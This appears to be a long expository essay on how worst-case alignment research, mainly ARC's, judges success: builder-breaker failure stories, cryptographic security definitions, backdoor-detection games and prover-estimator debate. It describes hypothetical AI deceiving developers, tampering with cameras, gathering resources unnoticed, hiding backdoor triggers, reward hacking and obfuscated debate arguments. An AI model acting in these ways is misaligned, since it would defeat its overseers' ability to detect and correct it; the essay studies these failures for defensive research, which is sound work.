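# Formal conjectures as tests of success in worst-case alignment research

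## The informal stopping rule and what a checkable replacement needs

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their developers and users intend. Researchers in a small branch of the field, worst-case alignment, look for training methods that would work however the open questions about AI turn out, including questions that nobody can yet study by experiment. Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that the computer scientist Paul Christiano founded in 2021.

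Researchers in this branch have usually judged a method by trying to break it. They stop and count it as successful when, after serious effort, nobody can describe a plausible way for it to go wrong. This stopping rule depends on judgement, because people differ over what is plausible and how much effort is enough. Since 2022, ARC has tried to replace parts of that judgement with conjectures, which are mathematical statements that a proof or disproof could settle.

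The systems at issue are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called parameters, and large models have billions or trillions of them. Developers choose a training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss. The result is a program that does well on the examples but that no person designed.

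Developers mostly study how such a program behaves by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and averaging the results. They learn little this way about its behavior on inputs unlike those in the sample. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A test on ordinary inputs from 2026 would not reveal the abnormal behavior.

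### Why plan for the worst case

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) starts from one kind of failure, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Christiano calls such an AI "egregiously misaligned". Most techniques for avoiding this failure depend on facts about machine learning, such as what kinds of things networks learn, how they generalize to new situations, and what changes as they grow. Nobody knows these facts for future systems, so Christiano wants a method that does not depend on them. The method must also be competitive, meaning that it costs little more than the unsafe alternative and performs about as well, because developers might otherwise use the alternative.

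Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worry that a strategy that works on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Any method that relies on people being able to see through an AI's tricks has this weakness, and the warning signs may come late. Hilton (2024), in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, describes how ARC responds by making worst-case assumptions wherever a method's success at larger scale depends on unknown empirical facts.

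Christiano concedes that this is a much higher bar, perhaps an impossible one, but he thinks the work may be easier in some respects. Thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail often takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use extreme toy cases, because a method that works everywhere has to work in those cases too. They also don't need to predict what future AI will look like.

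The Alignment Research Center states on its website that the worst-case approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Commenting on the essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, TurnTrout made a similar point, arguing that researchers who keep assuming the worst about each simple idea end up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space" because they have discarded options that an experiment might have vindicated. A reply in the thread accepted experiments as a legitimate answer to an objection but expressed doubt about how far results on today's systems carry over to much more capable ones.

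How much the worst case matters depends on how likely ordinary methods are to fail. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the discussion under the post, he defined "break down" as the point at which people can no longer use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. On his figures, the worst-case programme prepares for the less likely outcome. He added that developers could still lose control in the other 70–80% of cases by applying workable methods badly, and he counts this risk among the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

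### The loop

In 2021, Christiano alternated between thinking of an alignment algorithm that might work and looking for a failure story, a concrete account of how that algorithm could lead to an egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive AI. If he found one, he dropped or changed the algorithm.

His simplest example is training on human feedback. A network learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any sequence of motor commands. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second network learns to imitate the ratings. To act, the AI searches for the plan whose predicted video would get the best rating.

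In the failure story, a predicting network has come to model the world better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that the network accounts for but no person could see in a video. With enough influence, the AI can tamper with the cameras so that they show a fiction, which can look better than any future that could really happen. The search ranks plans by how they look, so it selects one that gathers resources without being noticed and stages the fiction.

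Christiano thought this story was fairly likely to come true eventually, but far from certain. That was enough for his purposes, because he saw no contradiction between the story and anything he knew about the world. He then added detail to test whether the story was coherent. The AI might change some configuration files and open a security hole that nobody understands, or send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If its task is to design a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. The story remained coherent with these details, so he ruled out plain human feedback and kept looking for an alternative.

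Later that year Christiano and colleagues described the loop as a game, the builder-breaker method, in which a builder proposes training strategies and a breaker looks for cases where they fail. One person can play both parts. Their running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators where an AI guards a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict the video correctly, the AI must take the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to report such facts when asked.

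A round goes as follows.

1. The builder proposes a strategy: add a "reporter" to the network, a part that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer.
2. The breaker supplies a test case, which specifies how the prediction network might work inside and how the people who label the examples reason.
3. The builder says which reporter the training should produce in that case. It is one that translates the network's internal picture of events into human terms.
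4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. This one works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that as its answer.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, usually by pressing for details until it contradicts itself.

People always reach the right conclusion in the training examples, so the honest reporter and the imitator give the same answers there and have the same training loss. They differ only when a plan is clever enough to fool a human viewer, which is when an honest answer matters. The breaker wins this round because nothing in the strategy rules out the imitator. The breaker doesn't have to show that gradient descent would produce it, so the burden of proof is on the builder throughout.

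In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC called ELK "unsolved in the worst case" in this sense. For every strategy so far, its researchers could describe a case in which it would clearly fail, whether or not such a case would ever come up in practice.

### What counts as winning

Christiano recognised two ways for the loop to end well. The better one is to reach a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story. The algorithm has to be precise because a vague proposal is hard to attack. When Christiano could find no failure story for an idea, he filled in more details, which made such stories easier to find. An algorithm that survived when fully specified would be ready to build and test.

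The other way to succeed is to reach a negative result. If every algorithm fails in similar ways, a researcher can try to unify the failure stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible. Such an account would at least identify a simple hard case, or the extra facts about the world that any working method would need.

Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives all the stories at 25–50%. This is the chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can think of a plausible failure, not the chance that the strategy would be safe. He said that the number came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and that it would be crazy to be very confident on that basis. His best argument was a comparison with theoretical computer science and mathematics, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they cannot. In 2026 he gave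 ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. That forecast is about one group, one agenda and a deadline, so the lower number does not mean that he became less confident.

### Where plausibility begins

This method depends on what counts as a "plausible" story, and Christiano's standard was low. One of his stories concerns imitative generalization, a proposal to search only among models of the world that a person can understand. Suppose the AI learns a model at the level of atoms and predicts the camera data directly from the simulated atoms. Then nothing in training rewards it for connecting atoms to the things people care about, such as other people.

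The story was impossible because a computer cannot run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. Christiano repaired it by supposing a model that is only somewhat lower-level than human concepts, or merely alien to them, and the difficulty came back. He thought the repaired story could probably happen, so he returned to looking for a better algorithm. The exchange shows that ruling out a story requires an argument that it contradicts something, and that strangeness alone is not enough. If a story conflicts with an assumption researchers are willing to rely on, they can write the assumption down and discard every story that violates it.

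Readers of the post asked where this ends. One commenter set out a scale of five points at which a researcher might be satisfied:

- naive alignment, where somebody can tell a story about how the scheme works
- typical-case alignment, where people have searched hard for failures and failure does not seem the most likely outcome
- worst-case alignment, where they have searched hard and can think of no plausible failure
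- ordinary paranoia, where they can think of no failure that logic and physics allow
- security mindset, where they can also write out an argument for safety from concrete premises, each of them very likely true

The commenter placed Christiano at worst-case alignment and pointed out that this position is unstable, because it becomes ordinary paranoia under a loose standard of plausibility and the typical case under a strict one. Christiano replied that he saw a spectrum between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia and didn't need a firm line on it. The most plausible remaining story could grow less plausible over time until it was obviously absurd. He regarded the security mindset as a later stopping point in the same process. Once people have failed for a while to find a story, they can ask why and try to write an argument that no such story can exist.

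Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked how one can tell that a failure story is compelling enough to justify going back to the search for algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible". Shah then pointed out that one generic failure story would seem to pass this test against any proposal. In that story, whoever designed the training overlooked some circumstance, the model learned a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they missed, and that circumstance then arises.

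Christiano answered that a story has to end with something bad happening and has to explain how. For example, it has to explain why a particular rule of thumb leads the AI to kill people in a particular circumstance. He asks for more detail wherever the story looks doubtful, and backtracks if the details conflict. He can do this only a limited number of times, since nobody can specify a billion parameters one by one, so at some point he has to accept that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed that this "involves discretion". Shah said he did not disagree with the method but could not reproduce the intuitions it requires.

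This seems to me the most damaging exchange in the thread, though

Shah offered it only as a remark about what he could do himself. If two careful researchers apply a stopping rule differently, one may stop where the other would continue, and they can't use the rule to determine who is right.

Another commenter pointed out that being unable to think of a failure story is different from there being none. Christiano thought the difference unimportant until somebody has an algorithm that resists every attack, which he considered a long way off. At that point, he expected people to switch to looking for a reason why no failure story exists. Even then, he expected convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure story, rather than a literal proof of safety.

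Christiano acknowledged that the problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", both about what makes a story plausible and about which assumptions an algorithm may use. A theorist who claims that an algorithm runs slowly on some network of points and lines can, if challenged, list every point and line. Too much happens in the world for anyone to specify a story about it that completely. Christiano still hoped that there is "some precise problem here that we are groping towards", and pointed to cryptography, which also began with informal stories about attackers. He and his colleagues based their rules on a weaker form of that hope. Players may leave a counterexample vague as long as they could make it more precise on demand, much as a mathematician leaves routine steps out of a proof.

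### Five things "checkable" can mean

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes how the game naturally moves from informal plans and objections to formal ones. If the breaker can raise only a fiddly technical objection to an informal plan, that is a good sign, because the plan is plausible on its own terms and now needs a more formal statement before anyone can judge it. But a formal statement can be checkable in one way and not in another, so it helps to distinguish five properties.

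A statement is precisely stated if its terms are defined clearly enough that nobody can dispute what would make it true. It is refutable by counterexample if, were it false, someone could show this with a single case that others could verify. It is provable if it can be derived from accepted premises. It is measurable on instances if people can run particular cases and get results that bear on it. It is adequate if its being true would achieve the informal goal that led someone to write it down, and an adequacy claim is the assertion that a statement is adequate.

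| Statement | Precise | Refutable by counterexample | Provable | Measurable on instances | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This program sorts any list of n items in at most n² steps | Yes, once "step" has a definition | Yes | Yes, for a suitable program | Yes | Depends on the use |
| This AI never deceives its users | No | In clear-cut cases | Not as it stands | Where people know the truth | Close to the goal |
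| A given labelling program marks none of this AI's answers as deceptive | Yes | Yes | In principle | Yes | Only if the labels are right |
| Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No outside goal |

Suppose the sorting program handles the items one at a time, moving each to the left by swapping it with its neighbour until the neighbour is no larger. After each item, everything handled so far is in order, so the whole list is in order at the end. The item in position k needs at most k − 1 comparisons and k − 1 swaps. Over all n items, that makes at most n(n − 1) = n² − n steps, which is within the bound. This is a complete proof, provided that a comparison and a swap count as one step each. If a swap is instead defined as three steps, because the machine has to copy one item aside, move the other and put the first one back, the worst case for the same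 program rises to 2n² − 2n, and the claim is false for every n from 3 upwards.

Measuring the program gives different information than the proof does. Ten different items have 3,628,800 possible orderings. The program takes about 52 steps on average for a random ordering, and only the fully reversed list takes the maximum of 90. A thousand random trials would give a good estimate of the average but little information about the worst case, because they would almost certainly miss the reversed list. The proof covers the worst case without running the program.

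In the claim about the AI, "deceives" has no agreed definition. It is unclear whether the word covers a false answer from a system that had no information to the contrary, or a true answer that misleads. The claim is still partly refutable, because some cases are clear under any definition. In the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues accept a counterexample only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. A system meets all three conditions if it predicts the camera image correctly because it has planned for a fake diamond, but says the real one is still in the room. However, if the tampering is beyond human understanding, the claim may be false without anyone being able to show it.

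Measurement has the same problem. People can score the AI's answers to questions where they know the truth, but the honest reporter and the imitator get the same score on those questions. Nothing can be proved until someone supplies definitions. In a comment on the 2021 post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked whether Christiano would want "alignment proofs" before letting a system become superintelligent. Christiano wanted proofs of the key properties that can be proved, along with experiments under deliberately bad conditions.

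Replacing the disputed word with a program can make the claim more precise. The program reads each answer and labels it deceptive or honest, and the claim becomes that it never labels an answer deceptive if the question has at most 1,000 characters. With the AI's randomness switched off, this claim is exact, and a single question could refute it. The number of possible questions is finite, so checking them all would in principle prove the claim if it is true, although an alphabet of 100 characters gives about 10²⁰⁰⁰ of them. Testing random questions gives an estimate of how often the program labels an answer deceptive. The new claim has four of the five properties, and whether it has the fifth depends entirely on the labelling program.

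A proposal can also be adequate but too imprecise to prove or refute. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) discusses a hoped-for tool that would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to the overview, a working version would solve both deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and reward hacking, in which it earns high scores by cheating. But nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture.

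The claim about even numbers is Goldbach's conjecture, which illustrates the difference between refutation and proof. A single counterexample would refute it. Computers have checked a huge number of cases without finding one, but no proof is known.

A single counterexample cannot refute a claim that something exists. A commenter on the 2021 post wrote Christiano's project as a claim of this kind: there exists an alignment proposal such that, for all plausible worlds, the proposal is safe in that world. A failure story rules out one proposal, but another may do better, and only a general argument could show that none will. The negative victory therefore needs a unified account of failure rather than a long list of stories. ARC's later conjectures also assert that some suitable algorithm exists, so the failure of one algorithm would not refute them either. Christiano calls ARC's current agenda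 "a specific and falsifiable technical bet" and sees a significant probability that, if it fails, ARC will find this out within 6–12 months. He can hardly mean that one counterexample would refute it. The evidence is more likely to be repeated failure on particular problems, and people will have to judge when there has been enough of it.

Adequacy differs from the other four properties because it links a formal statement to an informal goal, so it can't be proved. For example, a shop may want its customers' names in the order that customers expect. A sorting program that compares standard character codes puts "Zoe" before "adam", because capital letters come first in the code, but the proof about n² steps remains valid. People can still attack an adequacy claim in the old way, by describing a world in which the formal statement is true and the goal fails. Such a world is easy to describe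 for the labelling program. If the program judges answers by the camera footage, then an hour after the diamond has left the building, it will still pass the statement that the diamond is safe.

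## Three cases where a formal definition replaced failure stories

Cryptographers have been replacing stories about attackers with formal definitions since the early 1980s, and Christiano offered their field as a precedent in *My research methodology*. Alignment researchers have since done the same for hidden triggers in a model and for misleading arguments in a debate between AIs. All three efforts produced theorems, but each definition left out something that people still had to argue about informally.

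### Encryption

Someone who intercepts an encrypted message may learn something about its content without being able to read it. For example, they may be able to tell a yes from a no, or notice that today's message is the same as yesterday's. A designer can block every leak that anyone thinks of, but can't know whether others remain.

In *Probabilistic encryption & how to play mental poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) set the goal that an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and has the ciphertext (the encrypted message) should be unable to get any information about the original message. Claude Shannon had defined perfect secrecy in 1949 for adversaries with unlimited computing power, but it requires a secret key as long as the message, and each key can be used only once. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) considered only polynomial-time adversaries, whose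 computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, such as its cube.

Their definition, semantic security, compares two players.

1. A referee generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a private key, which decrypts. Both players get the public key.
2. The referee draws a message at random. Both players know how likely each possible message was.
3. One player receives the ciphertext. The other learns only how long the message is.
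4. Each player tries to state some fact about the message, such as whether it contains the word "yes".

The scheme is semantically secure if, for every fact about the message and every polynomial-time player who sees the ciphertext, some polynomial-time player who does not see it guesses the fact correctly almost as often. The difference between their success rates must be negligible, which means that as the key gets longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key length.

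An equivalent definition uses a simpler game. The attacker picks two messages of the same length, the referee flips a coin and encrypts one of them, and the attacker guesses which. The scheme is secure if no polynomial-time attacker beats 50% by more than a negligible amount. No public-key scheme can pass this test if it always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, because the attacker can encrypt both messages and compare the results with the referee's ciphertext. Encryption therefore has to use randomness, which is why the paper's title includes the word "probabilistic".

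Sloan (1986) argued in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* that people must define security rigorously before they can discuss whether a system has it. By then there were three very different definitions, two from Goldwasser and Micali and one from Andrew Yao, which turned out to be equivalent. When people start from different intuitions and end up accepting the same schemes, that is some evidence that a definition is adequate.

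Goldwasser and Micali proved that their encryption scheme meets the definition if a certain problem in number theory is hard. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. A number is a square modulo N if it is the remainder when some perfect square is divided by N. A quick test identifies some of the non-squares, but nobody knows a fast way to tell the rest from squares without the primes. The scheme encrypts the bit 0 as a random square and the bit 1 as a random non-square that the test does not identify.

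Suppose an efficient attacker could win the two-message game against this scheme 60% of the time. Then anyone could give that attacker a number of unknown type and use its guess to classify the number correctly 60% of the time. This contradicts the assumption that no efficient method classifies these numbers noticeably better than 50% of the time. The argument applies to every efficient attacker, including those whose methods nobody has imagined, so nobody needs to collect stories about them.

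However, the attacker in this game only watches. Real attackers can also send their own ciphertexts and see how the recipient reacts. They may also be able to alter a message without reading it. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, for example, anyone can turn an encryption of a bit into an encryption of the opposite bit without learning the original bit. Semantic security does not rule this out, though it would be a serious fault in a sealed auction.

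Around 1990, cryptographers responded with stronger definitions. In a chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker may also ask the referee to decrypt ciphertexts. One version allows this only before the attacker receives the ciphertext whose contents it must guess. A stricter version also allows it afterwards, for any ciphertext except that one. An attacker in either game can choose not to use this extra power, so a scheme that passes also passes the original test. The 1984 theorem remained true, but people changed their view of whether semantic security was enough for the systems they were building.

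### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers came to call a scheme with such a proof "provably secure". Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, examined several typical results and found that the formalism sometimes matched common sense, but that in other cases there were intuitive but convincing reasons to reject the conclusion the formal language suggested. They argued that the theorem-proof style often has limited relevance to the security of real systems and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers.

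In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich called these claims "utterly wrong" and accused Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding theoretical research in the field. In a later letter, he said he had opposed publication because the paper made no new technical contribution and belonged in the journal only as a position paper, not because he disagreed with it. Koblitz and Menezes would not change the title to identify it as a position paper, and the editor-in-chief added a preface that did.

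Another cryptographer answered that a security proof is an ordinary mathematical proof and raises the usual three questions: what exactly the theorem states, whether there is reason to believe its assumptions, and whether the proof is correct. These questions help sort the complaints. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes's later review of their critiques, lists side channels and message padding in SSL/TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic, under the heading of inadequate definitions. A side channel is information that leaks from the machine, such as how long it takes to decrypt a message. An attacker who uses one can get the secret without refuting any theorem about ciphertexts, and that counts against an adequacy claim.

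The two sides disagree less on this point than their language suggests. The proofs can be sound and worth having, as Goldreich argues, even if readers who see the words "provably secure" will expect more than the proofs deliver, as Koblitz and Menezes argue.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. For example, a model altered to misbehave from 2032 onwards has a backdoor with the date as its trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. An analogy with deceptive alignment motivated the work. The original function corresponds to a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function to a deceptive one, and the trigger to an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

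They defined defence as a game over some class of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f from the class.
2. The referee draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and the probability that it differs from f on a random input must be at most ε.
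4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more random inputs.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender judges a particular input rather than the whole model because Shafi Goldwasser and others showed in 2022 that attackers can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model alone would reveal.

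Christiano and colleagues make the attacker choose f before seeing the random trigger, because an attacker who saw the trigger first could make detection impossible. Take the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could choose f to output 1 on the trigger, and f* to output 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, together with an unrelated random input, so no method could do better than guessing.

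For a defender with unlimited computing time, the result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of functions that output 1 for every number at or above some threshold and 0 below it has a VC dimension of 1. These functions can give any single number either label, but they can never label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. More flexible classes have higher VC dimensions.

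Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible confidence is max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)), where Θ omits a constant factor. The defender can be nearly certain of winning if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

Flexible classes limit what the defender can detect. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, and let the distribution be uniform over d inputs that the class can label in every way. If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can change only the trigger's label. The new labelling is as normal for the class as the original, so the defender has no evidence of the change.

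If ε is much smaller, the attacker has to choose a function that is unusual for its class. The defender draws a modest sample of inputs, labels them with the given function, and uses a learning method to predict the label of the suspect input. Most such samples contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the method is in effect predicting f. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε of one in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs are enough, and the proof's constants give the defender a better than 99.8% chance of winning.

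That learning method takes exponential time, but a polynomial-time defender can use the same voting procedure if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence that does not require learning. A decision tree looks at one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf that gives the output.

Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and ε is 10⁻¹². The trigger follows one path through f and another through f*. Any input that satisfies the conditions along both paths gets different outputs from the two trees, and such inputs can make up at most 10⁻¹² of the total. The two paths must therefore have at least 40 steps between them, so at least one must have 20 or more. The path through f is unlikely to be that long, because the chance of landing on a particular leaf 20 steps down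 is about one in a million and there are at most 1,000 leaves. The defender can therefore reject any input whose path has 20 or more steps, and will be wrong at most about once in a thousand games. This takes a single run of the tree. Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if, like this one, it uses the way the function computes its output.

Other classes may need more sophisticated versions. A natural idea for logical formulas is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on a single input, yet every gate in it receives every combination at least one time in eight when the formula's inputs are random. The example shows how the idea fails, as a failure story would, but anyone can check it with algebra, without judging whether it is plausible.

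The negative result concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Circuits of polynomial size can express essentially any computation that is practical to run. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of rewriting programs. If two programs have the same size and behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. Researchers have studied the idea since 2001, and in 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such a method from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

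Christiano and colleagues proved that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, both exist. The attacker needs to change the output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, and no polynomial-time defender will do noticeably better than a coin flip.

A defender with unlimited time would win the same game easily. If every circuit in the class has a description of R bits, the class contains at most 2ᴿ circuits, so it cannot label more than R inputs in every possible way. Its VC dimension is therefore at most R, tiny compared with 2ⁿ. The circuit's description contains all the information needed to recognise the trigger, but an efficient defender cannot extract it.

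How much this means for AI depends on the analogy, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge its main flaw. A deceptive model's bad behaviour comes from its architecture and training, and the model need not work for a randomly chosen trigger. They consider defences based on learning unsatisfying because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They expect mechanistic defences to carry over better, but have few examples.

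The negative result is also hard to apply directly. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, though a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Developers have the training data and a record of the whole training process, whereas the defender in the game sees only the finished function. A defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger in their construction. They therefore suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was produced.

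### Debate

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In the recursive version that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced in 2018, one AI defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. An opponent picks a subclaim to dispute, the first AI splits that one further, and they continue until they reach a subclaim that a person can check.

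In *Debate update*, Barnes (2020) reported tests of this idea with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The experimenters had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments" and thought the problem might seriously limit debate.

For example, fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors, which may be infeasible to find. A debater who falsely claims that such a number is prime can divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run the fast test and know that one of these claims is false, but neither can find out which, so the honest debater loses despite knowing the right answer.

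*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the error. The prover still splits the claim into subclaims, but the estimator now gives a probability for each one. The prover then picks a subclaim where it thinks the estimator is wrong, and earns a reward if it correctly predicts whether the estimate is too high or too low. In the middle rounds, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. In the last round, it compares the estimate with a person's judgement.

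If one of q subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 1/q and the prover gains little.

The theorem requires the argument to be stable. Suppose errors in the estimates make each subclaim, taken separately, come out wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the main claim then comes out wrong with probability at most ρ · ε, for every ε and however the errors are correlated. This must hold at every step the debate might reach.

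For example, take nine true subclaims. If the main claim needs all nine, it could be wrong with probability 9ε, because the errors might never overlap, so ρ = 9. If it needs only a majority, at least five subclaims have to fail together for it to be wrong. On average at most 9ε fail, so the probability that five or more fail is at most 9ε/5, and ρ = 1.8.

For a debate with d rounds of splitting, the theorem has two parts.

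- Completeness: suppose that, on nearly all questions, the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable. Then an honest prover can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, however powerful the estimator is.
- Soundness: for every prover, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average reward to at most p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where p is the probability that the prover's answer is correct and η is a small error that a larger estimator can reduce.

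Together, these make honesty the prover's best strategy if the estimator responds well. Soundness does not require stability, so an obfuscated argument fails in either case. But a true claim also fails if the prover has only an unstable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

Stability also determines how many debates the developers need before they see a useful signal. The number is on the order of ρᵈ. For five rounds and the nine subclaims above, that is about 19 debates if each claim rests on a majority of its subclaims and about 59,000 if it needs all of them. In the latter case, the protocol has no advantage over an opponent who picks subclaims at random. The number of subclaims per round also has to stay small, because the bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 8 for every subclaim, which comes to about 134 million for nine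 subclaims.

The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it), which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the proof with the definition above, and joined the paper as authors. The revision appeared in July 2026.

It is still unknown whether real arguments are stable. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) introduced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, they wrote that they had not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They had proved that a stable version exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support a claim, but people would then need to judge whether the evidence is really independent. The 2026 revision still lists the question as open. It expresses hope that claims resting on many noisy observations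 will be stable, and suggests that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument.

In the discussion under the 2025 post, Barnes praised the formalization but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A protocol can always avoid obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one. The problem posed in 2020 was to tell obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that are also long and delicate, and Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the original examples. The theorem supports this reading, since it does not cover unstable honest arguments. Jacob Pfau suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist by having AIs debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge.

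Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with a version of the protocol on questions about long reading passages. Both roles started from a one-billion-parameter model, and larger models served as the judge. They report that the method consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and they attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training produces in practice.

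Their results provide little evidence about stability. To reflect the condition, they had the judge check each final claim several times and took a majority vote. This makes the final check more reliable, but it does not affect how much a claim depends on its subclaims. The theorem also requires an honest prover to know the answers to its own subclaims, and a one-billion-parameter model may be too weak for that.

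The experiment does bear on another gap, which is that the theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues does not show that training will find a good estimator. They proved that one exists by describing a procedure that nobody can run, because each step needs the true answers. The guarantee also assumes that the estimator can draw on the same knowledge as the prover, and that people's judgements in the last round have no systematic bias.

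### What each verdict settled

Of the three cases, the encryption theorem settled the most. Anyone who accepts the assumption about squares must also accept that no efficient eavesdropper can learn anything from the ciphertext alone. The stronger definitions later extended this guarantee to attackers who can have other messages decrypted. The assumption is a public mathematical problem that people can keep trying to solve. The remaining disputes concern channels that the game does not model.

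The backdoor theorems mostly showed researchers what not to look for. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector works for every circuit, so researchers don't need a separate failure story for each proposed detector. This resembles the negative result that Christiano would have counted as a success in 2021, but it applies to a game whose attacker differs from a training process in known ways. It leaves open whether a defender who knows how a model was trained could do better.

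The debate theorem showed that an honest opponent can defeat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw, which the 2020 experiments had given little reason to expect. Its practical value depends on how many true claims have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

Two of the three definitions have already changed, for different reasons. Chen, Li and Xun found the problem with stability by checking a proof. With semantic security, people had to notice that attackers would submit ciphertexts when encryption was used in practice, which the game did not account for. Checking the proof could not have revealed this, because the proof was correct for the game as written.

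## Heuristic arguments and the informal no-coincidence principle

Goldwasser and Micali started with the goal of keeping messages secret and looked for a definition to match it, whereas ARC started with a kind of reasoning that mathematicians already use. Mathematicians hold strong, often well-founded opinions about unproved statements, but no one has written down the rules they follow. ARC hopes to state those rules exactly and apply them to neural networks, where its researchers expect formal proof to be impossible.

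### Coincidences and reasons

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) uses the digits of π as an example. A number is normal if every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence, with each digit appearing one time in ten, each pair one time in a hundred, and so on. Most mathematicians believe that π is normal, but nobody can even rule out that its digits are all 0s and 1s from some point onwards.

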